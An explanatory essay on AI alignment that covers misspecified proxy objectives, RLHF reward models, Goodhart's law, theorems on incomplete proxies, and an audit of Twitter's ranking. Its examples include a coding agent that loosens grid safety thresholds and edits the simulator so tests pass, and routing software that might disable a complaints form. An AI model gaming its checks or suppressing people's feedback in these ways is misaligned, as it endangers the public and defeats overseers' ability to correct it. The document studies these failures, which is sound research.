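# Sustained human feedback and preference querying in optimising AI systems

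## What does it mean for an AI system to make human preferences irrelevant?

Many AI systems work by optimisation, which means they search among possible actions, or change over many rounds of training, to make some measured quantity as high as possible. People choose this quantity, usually before the system starts work. If it leaves out something they care about, the system can keep doing well by that measure while their wishes have no effect on what it does. Two remedies are sustained human feedback, in which people keep supplying judgements and corrections for as long as the system operates, and preference querying, in which the system asks people what they want.

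### Objectives and proxies

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) divide almost any autonomous system into two parts, a goal and an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for that goal. The goal takes the form of an objective, a function that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system tries to make that number as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the objective is usually called a reward function. A better algorithm raises the number faster or further without changing what it measures.

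In chess the objective is easy to write down, because winning is what the player wants. Elsewhere, designers have to give the system a proxy objective, which stands in for what people want. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine reported an example from Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford. She said that people in the street, if asked what they want from a self-driving car, will answer "collision avoidance". But a car that is very good at avoiding collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a drifting plastic bag. Misspecification is any such gap between the proxy objective and what people want. The proxy may measure the wrong thing, weight the right things wrongly, or leave something out.

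The trained system can also differ from the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that engineers commonly assume a trained model satisfies its training objective, and that this is almost never exactly true. The model has limited capacity, the training data are a finite sample, and the search for the best settings stops early. The paper cites a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them, and so could fail on an insect photographed somewhere else. It is therefore safer to judge a system's relation to human preferences by its behaviour than by its objective.

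### How a reward model stands in for people

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so the developers of chatbots have a second model learn one from examples. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After many such choices the developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output and expresses the prediction as a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

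P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so a single score means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When someone picks A, A's score goes up a little and B's comes down.

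In the next stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the original model. People don't judge these answers individually because, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), the process needs so much feedback that developers have to automate it with a model of human preferences.

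The reward model is therefore a proxy objective, and it can fail like any other. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents it as a mixture of two parts, one that tracks whether an output is acceptable and one that tracks a spurious feature that earned approval in the preference data. Suppose confident answers in the sample were mostly correct, so raters tended to choose them. If confidence stops predicting correctness once the system is in use, optimising the score shifts the system towards answers that are confident and wrong.

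A reward model that was a good proxy for human preferences when training ended can also become misspecified later, even if nobody changes the system. It records choices that particular people made in a particular period. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), existing approaches assume that a person's preferences are fixed and consistent, whereas real preferences shift with time and context and sometimes contradict each other.

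### A test for irrelevance

In the sense used here, human preferences are irrelevant to an AI system if no change in what people want, however large, would alter the system's behaviour while its objective stays fixed.

A delivery company might use software that sends each van by the route with the shortest travel time. To reach a certain customer, a van needs 20 minutes by a quiet residential street and 24 by the main road, so the vans take the street. The residents hate the noise and are free to complain. They write to the company, put up signs and talk to the local paper. The vans keep coming, just as often as they would if the residents loved them, because the software chooses routes by travel time alone.

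Human preferences are irrelevant to an AI system when its behaviour doesn't depend on them, even if the outcome is good. For example, a navigation system might send traffic down a residential street because that route is fastest. If a new bypass made the main road quicker, the residents would get their quiet street back, but their preferences would still have no effect on the routing.

Now suppose the software also runs the company's complaints form, and enough complaints will lead the managers to close the street to vans, which would add four minutes to every trip. If the software disabled the form to protect the faster route, it would be suppressing preferences, which means acting to stop people from expressing them or acting on them.

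Preferences can also be outweighed without being irrelevant. Suppose the residents rate their annoyance from 0 to 10, and the software minimises travel time plus half the average rating. At an average rating of 4, the street scores 20 + 2 = 22, which is still lower than the main road's 24, so the vans use the street. At 9, the street scores 24.5 and the vans take the main road. Residents who report a 4 don't get their way, but their preferences still count, because a high enough rating would have changed the route. A fixed penalty on decibels at the kerb, set by the designer, would also give the residents some quiet. But their preferences would still be irrelevant by the test, because the penalty would stay the same if they stopped minding noise altogether or began to mind it twice as much.

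*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is about fairness and manipulation rather than irrelevance, but two of its definitions come close to these distinctions. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram, with arrows between facts about the world, the system's decision and the utility the system maximises. A policy "responds" to a variable if, in at least one circumstance, setting that variable to another value would change the decision. If every optimal policy responds to a variable, that variable has a "response incentive".

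Access to a variable does not by itself give a system a reason to use it. In their example of university software that predicts applicants' grades, gender is among the inputs, but an optimal predictor doesn't need it because it carries no information about grades in the imagined cohort. Likewise, feeding the residents' letters into the routing software would do little for the residents. The software would use the letters only if they happened to predict congestion, and then only as information about traffic.

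Their other definition, the "instrumental control incentive", concerns variables that a system could gain by influencing. This incentive can exist only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to utility. In the plain routing problem no arrow leads from complaints to minutes, so the system gains nothing by tampering with complaints. The managers' readiness to close the street adds the missing arrow. That readiness gives the residents some power over the vans, but it also makes their complaints worth suppressing. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is, because it records which things affect which but not by how much. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

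Most real systems respond to some preferences and not to others. A chatbot trained by RLHF will usually give a shorter answer if asked, because raters rewarded answers that followed instructions. If the raters also rewarded flattery, and the public later tired of it, the finished chatbot would keep flattering users until its developers retrained it or a user told it to stop.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's principles

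Concern about this is much older than RLHF. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for people to interfere once they have started. He warned that anyone using such a machine must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

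The machine's speed matters in this argument as much as its purpose. Wiener granted that machines are in theory subject to human criticism, but added that the criticism may not take effect until long after it is relevant. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Likewise, the factory owner could have stopped the machine at any time but lacked the information that would have made him do so.

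In *Of myths and moonshine*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described what can happen when an objective omits something people care about. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. In the routing case, the variables include noise, the safety of children and wear on the road, but the objective depends on travel time alone. The software will choose a noisier route whenever that saves a minute, even though making noise is not its aim.

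Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk given at Google, used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to show how even a modest goal can make human preferences irrelevant. The broom's score depends only on whether a cauldron is full. A broom that maximises its expected score never stops adding water, because even at 99.9% certainty that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise the probability further. The broom causes a flood without ever departing from its program.

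The qualifier "often" in Russell's remark matters. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* observes that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when optimisation drives the variables in the objective to unusual values, but this is less clear when they need only reach plausible ones. Routing software that accepted any trip under half an hour would gain nothing by sending traffic down the street to save a few minutes, though its objective would not keep traffic off the street either. The claim has been proved for one class of cases. In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study, if optimisation of an incomplete proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

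Russell's own remedy is to change what the machine optimises. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the usual practice, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it, the "standard model" of AI. He proposes three principles to replace it. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine built on these principles should pass the test above, because its objective depends on what people want and their behaviour is its evidence of what that is.

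All of this depends on the system continuing to receive evidence about what people want. Suppose the routing software thinks it equally likely that the vans disturb residents by the equivalent of six minutes of travel or that residents do not mind at all. If it can never learn which is true, it will do best by counting the disturbance as three minutes. Using the street saves four, so the vans drive through whatever the residents want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general point that a machine with uncertainty it can never resolve can treat the average of the possible objectives as its definite objective, but that this no longer works once further evidence is possible. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the two models as the flow of preference information from people to the machine at "run-time", that is, while it is operating. He told Quanta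 Magazine that this information is hard to read correctly because people's behaviour is far from rational and their preferences change.

### Correction and asking

Preferences that have become irrelevant can regain their influence in two ways. The first is for people to correct the system through feedback. Human feedback, in the broad sense, is any signal from people that changes a system's objective or behaviour, including comparisons, ratings, corrections and instructions. The delivery company's managers might read the letters and add a term for noise to the objective. A chatbot's developers might collect new comparisons of its latest answers and train it again, which is called iterated RLHF. For such corrections to happen, somebody has to notice the harm, which Wiener's factory owner failed to do. Somebody then has to trace it to the system, and somebody with the power to change the objective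 has to do so in time.

Alternatively, the system can ask people what they want, which is called a preference query. The routing software, for example, might query the residents before it sends the first van. Quanta Magazine illustrates the reasoning with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once therefore has an expected value of +10, but asking first has a higher one, because Harriet will turn the room down if she would dislike it. Harriet does not have to notice a problem or complain, but the robot has to recognise that it is unsure what she wants. If it became certain, rightly or wrongly, it would lose this reason to ask.

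## How does an incomplete objective sacrifice what it leaves out?

A system that neither asks people what they want nor receives corrections has only its original objective to guide it. Money, time, road space and attention are scarce, and using them for one thing makes them unavailable for another. A system that keeps raising whatever its objective mentions may therefore take resources from whatever the objective omits, even though it gains nothing from the damage itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of this process and proved when it must hurt people, and how badly.

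### A world with limited resources

The people in the model care about L attributes of the world. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and a utility function U gives the value people place on each state. People always want more of every attribute, so U increases whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. Harms are included with their signs reversed, so for the residents in the routing example, the attribute would be quiet rather than noise.

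A second function, C, measures the resources a state uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C also increases with every attribute, so having more of anything people value uses more resources. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

People in this model can change the world only through a "robot", the paper's word for any AI system. They give it a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, because a complete list would be too hard to write. The proxy correctly rewards increases in every attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or, if it has no upper limit, grows indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results hold for any optimisation method that eventually succeeds.

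### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is the result mentioned earlier: if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximised the proxy in a state where one omitted attribute, k, is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute j that the proxy includes. If the increase in j were small enough, the new state would be feasible, and the proxy would be higher because it depends on j and not on k. So the robot cannot have maximised the proxy while k was above its floor.

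This argument doesn't use the utility function. Whether people value k slightly or more than everything else combined, it ends at its minimum, so their preferences about k are irrelevant in the sense defined earlier.

The robot can also know about the preferences its objective leaves out. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it did not know that people value such things. Dragan (2024) explains in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that a language model can now predict that the owner would object. She now worries that developers have no reliable way to extract this knowledge and make it part of what the system optimises.

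The result could matter less for two reasons. First, the proof assumes that C rises with every attribute, but some attributes support each other instead of competing. If tired drivers delivered fewer parcels, cutting their rest would free nothing for deliveries, and the theorem wouldn't apply to rest. Second, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, a final state with omitted attributes at their floors may not be bad. If a law caps the noise of delivery vans at a level residents barely notice, the floor for quiet is high, and residents lose little when the software reaches it.

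### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. One condition is that, for any level of utility u, the set of states that are both feasible under the resource constraint and worth at least u to people must be compact. For a set of lists of numbers, this means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So if someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

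The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to make things terrible before it reaches its minimum. When both conditions hold, optimisation will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low.

The proof extends the swap used for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value in the set of feasible states with utility at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one raises the proxy, so the new state must be outside the set. Since it is still feasible, its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually exceed the set's maximum, and utility will stay below u from then on. If the proxy exceeds that maximum only from time to time, utility falls below u each time it does.

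Theorem 2's compactness condition can fail in a world with just two attributes, x and y, measured from today's level so that either can be negative. Suppose x + y can be at most 0, utility is x + y, and the proxy mentions only x. The robot can move from (0, 0) to (1,000, −1,000) and leave people exactly as well off as before, because each unit lost from y is offset by a unit gained in x. The feasible states with utility of at least 0 form an infinitely long line, so the set isn't compact and Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee harm.

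Now let utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each further gain helps less and each further loss hurts more. Utility is −2 at (0, 0), about −20 at (3, −3), −148 at (5, −5) and −22,000 at (10, −10). It keeps falling without limit as x rises and y falls, unless y has a lower bound. A bound of −3, for example, would stop the fall at about −20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture the difference between these two worlds with a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

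(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

which is the utility gained when one more unit of resource goes to that attribute. It measures how much people care about the attribute in the current state, allowing for what it costs. In the world where utility is x + y, both sensitivities are always 1. In the other world the sensitivity of x is e^(−x), so at (3, −3) another unit given to x adds about 0.05 while the unit taken from y costs about 20.

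Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds under three conditions: U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, every attribute always has at least some minimum cost, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, without ever rising. Many human wants plausibly meet the sensitivity condition, since a person with plenty of something usually gains little from more of it, while running out of something else can be a disaster.

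### A recommender system, step by step

The paper illustrates the model with a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of these four values. Users have limited attention and a screen has limited space, so the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

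Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system replaces a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. The table shows how the attributes change as the system shifts resources evenly towards those in the proxy.

| State | Proxy | Utility | Sensitivity of each mentioned attribute | Sensitivity of each omitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
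| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no upper limit |

At first the system helps people, because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. Moving a unit of resource to them adds 0.50 to utility, while taking it from elsewhere subtracts only 0.07. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum. Any further shift is overoptimisation, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where further gains on it make people worse off. At (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back where it started, though the proxy is seven times as high.

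The last step makes the worst trade-off, raising the proxy only from 14 to 14.14 while eliminating all remaining diversity and well-being. A designer who valued them even slightly would reject this step, but the system takes it because the proxy still increases.

The example shows optimisation turning from beneficial to harmful, but the loss is bounded because the floors are at zero. With these floors, a less incomplete proxy does better. Optimising the sum of three attributes would give a final utility of about 17.3, which is better than the starting point, while optimising a single attribute would give 10. Omitting an attribute guarantees severe loss only when the floors are low enough.

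If people came to value diversity and well-being three times as much, the system would still follow exactly the same path. The starting state would be worth 44 and the final state would still be worth 14.1, so the loss would be about 30 instead of 2.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, counting ten kinds of engagement that included replies, retweets and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses and analysis before auditing the ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

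They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, and answered questions about the emotions and politics involved. Some people took part more than once, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) counted 1,730 usable responses in an earlier preprint of the audit with the same title.

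Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The preprint scores "no" as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1. On this scale, all ranked tweets averaged 0.526 and all chronological tweets 0.507, while ranked political tweets averaged 0.465 and chronological political tweets 0.519.

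The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Participants said that these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Yet Twitter's experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Twitter was therefore succeeding on its proxy while showing users political tweets that they valued less.

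This fits the direction of the model but is far from its limit, since the average of 0.465 is well above the floor of −1. For tweets in general, the ranking benefited users slightly. The audit also compared two feeds at only one moment, so it cannot show whether the ranking once served users better and then became worse for them as Twitter optimised harder. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

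A person's stated preferences also don't cover everything in the model's utility function. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had asked to see, and the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets that were by the other political side or hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gave every user what they asked for might still be bad for the community, which the recommender example counts as a separate attribute.

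If a platform has pushed engagement far past the turning point, the table suggests that it could restore much of what it lost without losing much engagement. Some evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. This is weaker evidence about the loss to a platform's actual objective, because enjoyment is not the same as engagement.

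### Proxies that go along with what they omit

Designers choose proxies that, in their experience, correlate with what people want. This is a serious objection to a model in which the proxy and the omitted attributes always compete. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true objective across the situations that arise under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy.

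One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, where the autonomous cars drive much as people do, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commuters did worse than under the base policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Training that also kept the system's behaviour close to the base policy could avoid the loss.

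The recommender example has the same pattern. Between (1, 1, 7, 7) and (5, 5, 5, 5) the proxy and utility rise together, so a designer with data only from that range would conclude that the proxy was excellent. Dragan describes how a reward model can learn this mistake. A few emojis improve a chatbot's answers, so raters reward them, and the reward model gives emojis a positive weight. If the training data includes no answers with far too many emojis, nothing in it teaches the model to stop rewarding more. She has the same worry about persuasion, which can help a student learn in small amounts but is manipulation in large ones. In these cases the attribute is in the objective, so the problem goes beyond the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. Their model assumes that people always want more of every attribute.

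In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use a simple model to study how strongly a proxy must correlate with the true goal to be safe. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and suppose that someone keeps only the options with the highest M. In most of their cases, the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

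How far one can safely select on the measure M depends on how often it differs greatly from the goal G. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, extreme values are very rare and M stays useful for a long time. With a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that M still tracks G until one selects more narrowly than about one option in 50 billion. But if the distribution has a heavy tail, so that extreme values are fairly common, most options with a very high M have it because of a large discrepancy. In that case, they suggest selecting no further than the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, and no further than the top 14% at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With heavy enough tails, M and G become negatively correlated among the top options, and further selection does harm.

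Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, raising M also raises the expected goal without limit, even though the correlation between M and the goal fades to zero among the top options. They call this the benign case. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is small, so the expected goal falls towards its minimum as M rises.

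These results cast doubt on the claim that every imperfect proxy ends in disaster. They differ from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in where high proxy scores come from. In the recommender example, the proxy exceeds 10 only because resources have been taken from diversity and well-being, so optimisation itself creates the gap between the proxy and utility. A platform can raise its click count by finding better videos, which does the community no harm, or by giving more space to outrage. The statistical results suit a system that picks among existing options, while the resource model suits one that is powerful enough to rearrange the world and has run out of harmless improvements.

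Sometimes an objective also protects what it omits, because people react to what the system does. For example, users who dislike their feed may leave and stop clicking. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. An objective that measures engagement over a long enough period would therefore preserve some of what users say they want, but only the part that affects whether they stay. It would not protect people who have never used the platform but are harmed by a viral post.

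### Optimisers that stop early

Theorems 1 and 2 describe where an optimiser ends up if it runs for ever, which no real optimiser does. Neither theorem gives the speed at which it gets there, so a system could in principle satisfy every condition and do only good for its whole working life. In the recommender example, stopping anywhere before (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than at the start.

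However, harm can occur before optimisation reaches its limit. The systems that Laidlaw and colleagues trained performed worse than their base policies within ordinary training runs. The protection that weak optimisation provides also disappears as systems get better at optimising. Dragan said in October 2024 that imperfect reward models were doing little damage because systems could not yet optimise them well in new situations, and because what those systems could do was "not that big of a deal". She expected the serious risks to come when systems could pursue a goal coherently in circumstances unlike their training.

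Designers would also find it hard to stop the system early at the right point. The proxy rises from the first row of the table to the last, so its value of 10 at (5, 5, 5, 5) doesn't show them that they should stop there. They would have to compare the sensitivities, which requires knowing how much people care about diversity and well-being once the system has already changed how much of each there is. The proxy doesn't contain this information, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version of the model in which a person watches the state of the world and updates the proxy along the way.

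## Could the objective be specified well enough in advance?

Nobody would have to monitor or correct an optimiser whose proxy was good enough from the start. In the recommender example, adding a third attribute to the proxy reduced the damage, so a long enough list of attributes, or enough human judgements, might make a system safe to leave alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information that such a proxy must contain. They argue that a very capable system in a complex environment would need more information than any designer could supply.

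### Measuring a catastrophe

The result is about consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how it came about. An outcome can be the whole course of events after the system starts work. Training a system to imitate people uses what the paper calls a deontological objective, because it scores the actions themselves. Imitation mostly limits a system to what people already know how to do. A consequentialist objective can reward a system for finding a cure for cancer that nobody knows how to find, but also for using strategies that nobody thought to forbid.

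In the model, the true objective r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system optimises a proxy r̂ instead. It knows its environment and chooses the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest expected proxy score.

Falling short of the best possible outcome isn't necessarily a disaster, so the paper sets its threshold for disaster between two other benchmarks. The higher one, "contemporary value", is the best expected performance of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true objective. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. It achieves nothing, but it leaves the world much as it was.

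The lower benchmark, "primordial value", is the best that people can expect when a system knows its environment perfectly but optimises an objective with no information about what they want, such as an untrained reward model with random settings. A superintelligent robot optimising that objective might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score. Random behaviour is harmless in this model, so the danger comes from the system's competence. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be close to zero, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two benchmarks.

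In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace their original lower benchmark because it depends on what an optimiser with an unrelated goal would bring about. The new benchmark is the value of a very simple course of events that is statistically independent of human preferences. The paper also treats catastrophe as a matter of degree. In its small grid world, carrying on without the AI is worth about 7.8 and an unrelated course of events is worth 0, so a system that achieved 3.9 would lose half the value of carrying on without it. A robot that knocks over a vase would lose almost none. The new benchmark does not affect the bound below, which assumes that all outcomes have the same expected value before anyone learns what people want.

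### The lower bound

The paper measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true objective. If a designer describes their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long. If the message consists of choices between pairs of answers, each choice supplies at most one bit.

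The bound also depends on attainability, which is the chance that a capable system aiming for a particular outcome would achieve it, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and T the safety threshold. Let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that comes from optimising an uninformed objective. Theorem 1 states that, for expected performance to reach T,

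I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(T ‖ B) / p

where d(T ‖ B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

The function d is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability T to one that lands heads with probability B. With a threshold T of 0.5 and a baseline B of 0.01, the two terms are 2.82 and −0.49, so the divergence is about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

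A simplified case in the paper shows why not knowing which outcomes are attainable multiplies the information a designer must supply. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, of which only one is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The system will bring about whatever outcome the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the million groups. Raising the chance of a safe top-ranked outcome from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits of information per group. Knowing what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the total is about 2.33 million bits. The designer has to specify further good outcomes to fall back on whenever the preferred ones turn out to be impossible.

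The requirement in this worked case is about 290 kilobytes, which is less than the plain text of most novels and not prohibitive. Collecting 2.3 million comparisons would be expensive, but a large company could probably do it. If the best attainability were one in a trillion, however, the designer would need 2.3 trillion comparisons, or nearly 300 from every person alive. A reward model with ten billion 16-bit parameters could not store the result, because it holds only 160 billion bits. The rarity of good outcomes matters much less, since lowering B from 0.01 to one in a million raises the divergence only from 2.33 bits to about 9.

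### The power-grid agent

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. It now scores very well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

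An incompetent agent could hardly do this much damage, since it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The utility company could forbid the agent to modify the thresholds or the simulator once someone had thought of the risk, but there are too many other ways to fail for the company to list them all beforehand.

An outcome in this example is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. The paper suggests that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This probably overstates the requirement, because the divergence term depends on how many bits it takes to find some safe outcome, and a complete record includes many details nobody cares about. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The argument that the requirement is impossible to meet therefore depends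 mainly on attainability and on how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to others.

### Do human values generalise?

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula is the same except that p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cell.

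They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cell are possible or impossible together, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching one of its members. But if each outcome is possible or impossible independently of the others, the cell can be much easier to reach. With a million outcomes in a cell, each having a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable. The bound in the worked case then drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7.

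Real cases lie between these extremes. A storm that brings down a power line rules out every future in which that line carries electricity. But people value a hospital having power whether it comes from the line or a generator, so equally valuable outcomes need not depend on the same circumstances. If human values mostly concern broad features like this, the cells are large and varied, and the designer needs far less information than the paper suggests.

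Critics can respond that a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned much of what people approve of and object to, in situations that no designer listed. A modest number of human judgements might be enough to direct it towards a concept it has already learned. Marklund and colleagues cite Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* among the works that dispute how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, but their own theorems do not model what a pretrained network has already learned.

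The reply is a strong answer to concerns about a proxy built from nothing, but it offers less assurance of safety, partly because, as Dragan noted, a system can predict what people would object to without optimising to avoid it. A learned proxy that is nearly right can also lead to the worst result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them only to be healthy. An assistant that treats the choice as a matter of taste will serve more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

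Their mathematical example has three states. An ordinary state is worth 0 per step, an unpleasant means to an end is worth −1, and the end is worth a large amount. Suppose the end is worth 100 and the system spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state before each new chance to pursue it. Completing this cycle is worth about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it values the unpleasant state at 5, because people often choose to go there. Staying in that state then scores 5 per step on the proxy, compared with about 1.03 for completing the cycle. The system therefore stays there for ever, at a true value of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. A scientist's assistant with this fault might keep writing grant applications without ever running an experiment.

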